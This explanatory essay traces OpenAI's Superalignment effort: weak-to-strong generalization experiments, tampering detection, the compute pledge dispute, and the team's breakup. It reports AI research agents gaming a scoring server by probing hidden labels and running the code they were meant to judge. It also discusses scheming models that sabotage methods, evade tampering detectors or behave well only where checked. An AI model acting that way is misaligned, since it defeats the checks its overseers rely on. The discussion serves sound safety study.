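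Ansh Radhakrishnan went further in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, posted to LessWrong the same month, and urged researchers to treat the two approaches as a single research direction. He wrote the post with substantial help from three others. In one of his examples, a rater reads a model's criticisms of two answers, chooses one of the answers and states how confident they are in the choice. A reward model then trains only on the confident choices. He conceded that a single experiment could not yet test both approaches well, because a GPT-2-level supervisor is far too weak to follow instructions or use a critic.

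Radhakrishnan wanted separate tests for models that scheme and models that do not. For models that do not scheme, researchers can hide the correct answers and see how close a method gets to them. For scheming models, he proposed that one team train copies of the model to sabotage a method and another team show the method still works. This second test may be unfair to methods that examine a model's internals, because the first team has to be free to alter those internals in ways a real schemer probably could not. He did not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on scheming models, though he did not think this was fatal. Burns and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming that a model that has had only its initial training has no long-term goals and so does not scheme.

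Radhakrishnan also questioned whether people need to train on easy problems and hope for good results on hard ones. Humans can check work in some very difficult fields, such as designing secure cryptography. He thought it would probably be easier to train an AI in those fields and hope that its skill carries over to alignment research of similar difficulty. A scheming model could still tell the two fields apart and behave well only in the one that people can check.

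### An easier special case

In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (23 December 2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues suggested working on a narrower problem. They assumed that people have instruments, such as cameras or software tests, that would show them everything they need to know if the AI didn't tamper with the readings, so the supervisor's only serious error is to believe a reading that the AI has faked.

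Greenblatt and colleagues thought detecting tampering was an easier problem for two reasons. First, an AI that tries to tamper and fails may leave evidence. Second, when several instruments agree because all is well, the cause should be similar to the cause in cases people have already checked, whereas faked agreement has a different cause. If the model's internals reflect that difference, researchers can look for it there. By contrast, the confidence loss may fail when a model represents what humans believe more prominently than what is true. No method worked on all of OpenAI's tasks, which Greenblatt and colleagues took as some evidence that no general method exists. Their main difficulty was that they could not define tampering precisely enough to tell whether a given dataset contained the right kind.

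Commenters criticized that weakness. One argued that training against a tampering detector also teaches the AI to avoid getting caught, and that a smart enough AI will end up evading the detector instead of behaving well. Another pointed out that flattering or manipulating a human rater differs only by degree from pleasing the rater honestly, so the detector has no clear line to find. A defender of the approach replied that they hoped a model would represent serious tampering distinctly enough for a detector that reads its internals to find it, however capable the model became. No experiment in the post tests this on a very capable model.

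A poster on the Alignment Forum asked in January 2025 whether weak-to-strong generalization was an alignment technique at all. The poster noted that OpenAI had introduced it as a model of the problem of supervising superhuman AI, but that people had come to discuss it as an alternative or complement to scalable oversight. One commenter used the term for both a research area and the effect it studies, and said a technique would have to specify how humans give their demonstrations and how the student learns from them. That seems right, since the confidence loss is a technique, and Burns and colleagues' three-step comparison is a way of testing techniques.

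### Leike's view in July 2024

Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the results in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He cared little about the language tasks and more about reward modelling, where the students had hardly improved on their supervisors. He took this as some evidence that RLHF "will not, in fact, scale". Human raters could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good, but he expected ordinary RLHF to leave much of a model's ability unused once models became smarter than their raters.

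He added that humans differ from small models, so this was reasoning by analogy and not proof. The analogy could understate the real problem, since a model may learn people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, or overstate it, since people can look things up and ask for help.

A student model that falls short of its ceiling is underperforming, which is a different problem from deception. Leike nevertheless made what he called a bold claim, that getting models to use their full abilities would do much to solve deception. He reasoned that if noticing bad behaviour is easier than getting away with it, a monitor that uses everything it knows should catch a model of similar size. He granted that a deceptive model might wait for a better opportunity. His argument also depends on the monitor trying to catch bad behaviour, and Radhakrishnan's doubt about scheming models applies to monitors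 as well.

### Later experiments, and AI agents that ran their own

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiment with a small Qwen model supervising a larger Llama model. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The group then tried to strengthen the effect with different losses, repeated relabelling and filters for bad labels, mostly without success. A version of the confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but that result was too weak to rule out chance. OpenAI had also seen little benefit from the confidence loss with models of that size. EleutherAI concluded that people would still need a more reliable source of correct answers to check whether a model had generalized as they wanted.

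Theoretical work suggested similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on the student's errors. These bounds depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and on what the training rewards. The paper also supports OpenAI's finding that too much training on weak labels does harm.

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better weak-to-strong training methods. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.

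The supervisor had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, much like the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. When the researchers didn't give the agents separate starting ideas, the agents soon converged on a few similar approaches and did much worse.

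One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 78%, looks for labels that the supervisor is likely to have got wrong. It prompts the untrained student for its preference, wording the question several ways, and compares the answers with the supervisor's labels. It uses the comparison to estimate how reliable each label is, corrects the doubtful ones and trains the student on the result. It then repeats the process twice with the improved student.

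The 97% probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit unlimited predictions and tune their methods to the test. To check, the researchers tried the best method on new tasks, where it reached 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best reached 75% in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough, and they had tried only one method.

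The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheats they detected.

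They could detect them partly because the agents' methods were still simple enough for people to understand, and they expect that to change if agents train only for a better score. Anthropic acknowledged that the problem it picked was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are much vaguer. It hoped that better weak-to-strong methods might eventually train AI to judge the vaguer problems. The agents found their methods using a server that had the correct labels, but judging vaguer problems would need a method that works where nobody has those labels.

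## Was the compute pledge kept, and what did "superalignment" mean after the team ended?

The Superalignment team needed a lot of computing power, or "compute", for work such as retraining GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels. In July 2023, OpenAI had pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge did not cover chips that OpenAI bought or rented later.

Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and its total doubled every year (invented figures). A fifth of the original chips would be 20,000. Three years later, OpenAI would have 800,000 chips, and 20,000 would be 2.5% of them.

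The wording also left open how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. Someone familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained this to the team. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. With the invented figures, the three readings give very different amounts:

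| Reading (percentages of the July 2023 total) | Chips in year 1 | Share of all chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Share of all chips in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1% | 17,000 | 2.1% |

OpenAI researchers described the pledge inconsistently. Leike described it on Twitter as 20% of the company's "compute to date", but Nat McAleese, who worked on superalignment, described it as "20% of all of OpenAI's compute". Someone who had read only McAleese's description could reasonably have expected the team's compute to grow with the company.

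### What people thought the pledge proved

Leike called the pledge the largest investment ever made in alignment and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment in total. Mowshowitz noticed the words "to date" in the pledge and expected the team to need more later, but he thought the amount far exceeded anyone's expectations.

Jeffrey Ladish thought the pledge was a strong signal that OpenAI was not just paying lip service, provided that the team did more than relabel RLHF. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He argued that AI companies already needed to steer their models better to sell them, so the spending was little evidence of OpenAI's motives. Leike gave an assurance that most of the work would not be immediately profitable. Habryka was glad of the intention but did not yet trust Leike's word, and expected OpenAI's culture to prevail over it.

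Liron Shapira gave OpenAI credit for a different reason, which was that the company had exposed itself to accusations of failing to meet its own standard when it did not need to. But a pledge only exposes a company to this if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute the company had in July 2023, and if Kahn's source is right, the team itself did not know how to count its share.

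### The resignations and the end of the team

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing, but after the staff rebelled he said he deeply regretted it. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever no longer helped direct the Superalignment team and had no access to its work, despite reports that he was still co-leading it remotely.

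The team then began to lose members. William Saunders resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information.

On 14 May, the day after presenting GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving. Leike confirmed his resignation within a day. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist, and the *New York Times* reported that co-founder John Schulman would take over Leike's role. LessWrong members who followed the news in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* could not at first confirm the report about Schulman.

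Commenters looked for clues in a podcast interview with Schulman that came out that week. One found it terrifying, because Schulman thought AGI might be only a few years away and proposed little beyond being careful and cooperating with other companies. Another thought the interview had gone about as well as it could have, arguing that Schulman was still in a different job when he gave it and that OpenAI's lack of a plan was not news.

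On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his resignation. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", and they had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he thought OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

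According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who belonged to the team while on leave from his university, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that OpenAI was splitting up the team and merging it into others. He had half expected Sutskever to leave after the fight over the board, but Leike's resignation shocked him.

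OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to that explanation, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on 18 May. They thanked him and promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. If so, OpenAI was changing what the research was about as well as how it was organized, since the team had existed to work on models that nobody had yet built.

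### Did the team get its compute?

In a report published on 21 May, Kahn cited about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

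The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, so outsiders cannot judge how much each of them knew. Other evidence supports their account. A person on the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute. In a podcast interview in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said that the pledge had been key to recruiting many people and that OpenAI had broken it. He spoke under his own name, but OpenAI had fired him, so he had reason to resent the company.

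It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. If it meant 20% each year, Kahn's sources show that OpenAI failed in the first year. If it meant 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, the team could have received far less than 20% in its first ten months without OpenAI breaking the pledge. OpenAI had also promised the compute to work on aligning superintelligence, not only to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute.

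These readings are possible, but they don't explain why OpenAI's leaders kept refusing the extra requests, or why they would not tell the team about a plan to supply the compute later. The team almost certainly did not get the compute its members had good reason to expect. None of Kahn's sources gave a figure for how much it received.

The sources disagreed about when the compute problems began. Five said they got worse after the fight over the board in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. One forum commenter, who recalled hints of this in reporting on Altman's firing, thought the shortage had almost certainly helped turn Sutskever against Altman, but that is a guess. If the team was short from the start, OpenAI was failing to supply the compute even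 while Sutskever, the team's co-leader, sat on the board.

More people who worked on AGI safety left OpenAI afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 remained. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, another former employee, testified in court that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband its AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams. The Superalignment team had ended in May 2024, so this account probably combines two separate closures.

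### How forum posters read the events

One LessWrong commenter called the resignations good news. The commenter had briefly hoped in 2023 that OpenAI was taking alignment seriously, but came to see the Superalignment project as "safety-washing", a show of concern that would never slow the company down. The commenter thought the alignment researchers had already been powerless, so their leaving made little difference to the danger and exposed the pretence.

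Someone asked how the commenter could have been sure of this before the resignations. The commenter pointed to OpenAI's eager commercialization, the fight over the board and Altman's reported plans to expand global chip production. They also thought a company interested only in appearances would have picked exactly this research plan.

Another poster urged more caution, arguing that OpenAI contained factions that wanted different things. In this poster's view, Sutskever and Leike's faction wanted the project, and Altman's may have wanted it too, tolerated it, or agreed to it for the publicity. The poster reasoned that a company that cared only about appearances would have spent its money on marketing and lobbying instead of publishing niche policy research, since few policymakers had even heard of superalignment. The poster agreed that OpenAI was moving towards safety-washing, but thought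 things could have gone quite differently if the board fight had ended another way.

The first commenter accepted most of this description but denied that it changed the conclusion, arguing that if the faction that cares about publicity can drive out the other one, its motives are in effect the company's motives. On policymakers, the commenter suggested that OpenAI might be preparing for a future in which the public recognizes the danger and the government tries to take over or ban AGI research. A long record of safety work would then help OpenAI keep control.

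The cautious poster explains better how the project began. Hardly anything OpenAI did could count as evidence against the first commenter's theory, which can explain visible safety work as publicity and obscure safety work as preparation for later publicity. The first commenter is more convincing about what happened next, because when resources are short, the faction that controls the budget decides which promises the company keeps.

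In the thread, one commenter did not understand why people had thought the pledge was big, since a fifth of OpenAI's compute from July 2023 might be very little by 2027. Another replied that it had been big because OpenAI was so short of compute in 2023. Both can be right, because the pledge was hardest to meet in its first year, when Kahn's sources say OpenAI withheld the compute.

Posters mostly guessed about the timing of the departures. Some suspected that Sutskever had served a six-month notice period, because the news came almost exactly six months after the board fired Altman. Others objected that he was unlikely to have resigned on the day he voted with the majority to remove Altman. A notice period for Sutskever would also not explain why Leike left at the same time. One poster suggested, as "pure speculation", that OpenAI had scheduled the GPT-4o release to drown out the news, but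 added that Sutskever and Leike might have chosen the timing themselves.

Posters also debated how much to read into the departing researchers' silence. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or even to mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing the paperwork. Because of these agreements, a "no comment" could come from either a contented employee or a frightened one, and Leike's public criticism is more telling.

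### The word after the team

Leike had written "(super)alignment" in his list of neglected work, and the brackets let the word cover both present and future models. At Anthropic he kept discussing the technical problem, for example in his July 2024 talk on the limits of RLHF.

Aschenbrenner introduced the word to a new audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that includes a chapter titled "Superalignment". He used it much as OpenAI had, for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. He also kept most of OpenAI's plan, but he wanted to start by aligning somewhat superhuman models and using them for alignment research.

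The main change was how fast Aschenbrenner expected AI to improve. He thought that once AI could do AI research, it might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, so the automated researchers would have to keep up with rapidly improving systems. He wanted companies to be ready to spend a large fraction of their compute on automated alignment research during that period, which would be far more than the 2023 pledge. In the invented example above, 20% of the company's chips after three years would be 160,000, eight times the 20,000 pledged.

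Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied on LessWrong. He agreed that superintelligence might be near, that it could kill everyone and that AI companies were not serious about the danger, but he thought Aschenbrenner was wrong about whether alignment was tractable. Aschenbrenner had admitted that "muddling through" was in some ways a terrible plan, and Bensinger did not see how anyone could accept that and still favour a race to build superintelligence.

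Academic writers changed the definition more than Aschenbrenner did. OpenAI had written only about human intent, but *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now with Parallel Optimization of Competence and Conformity* (Kim et al., 2025) defines the problem as aligning superintelligence with human values so that it benefits society. *Redefining Superalignment* (Zeng et al., 2025) also includes values, and calls for humans and AI to adapt to each other. In 2026, the Mendocino Voice likewise described the OpenAI team's purpose as keeping AI in line with human values and under human control.

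On LessWrong, by contrast, "superalignment" increasingly meant the method of having AI do the alignment research. Simon Lermen's September 2025 post against "superalignment", for instance, uses the word in this sense.

The difference between the three meanings shows up if a drug company's manager tells a superintelligent AI to hide a dangerous side effect from regulators:

- *Following human intent.* An AI that hides the side effect does what the manager intends. It could count as aligned under OpenAI's definition, which did not specify whose intent matters.
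- *Sharing human values.* An AI that cares about patients refuses, so an AI that obeys the manager is misaligned.
- *Having AI do the research.* Developers ask today's AI to design and test training that would make the future system refuse. They are pursuing superalignment in this sense even if the training fails.

Someone who doubts that superalignment will work may therefore mean either of two things. In OpenAI's original sense of the word, they mean that nobody will get superintelligence to follow human intent. In Lermen's sense, they mean only that AI will not do the necessary research safely and in time, which leaves open whether people could solve the problem more slowly by themselves. Both senses appeared in the 2025 argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares used the word for the problem when they wrote about an AI able to "solve" superalignment, while Lermen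 used it for the proposed solution.
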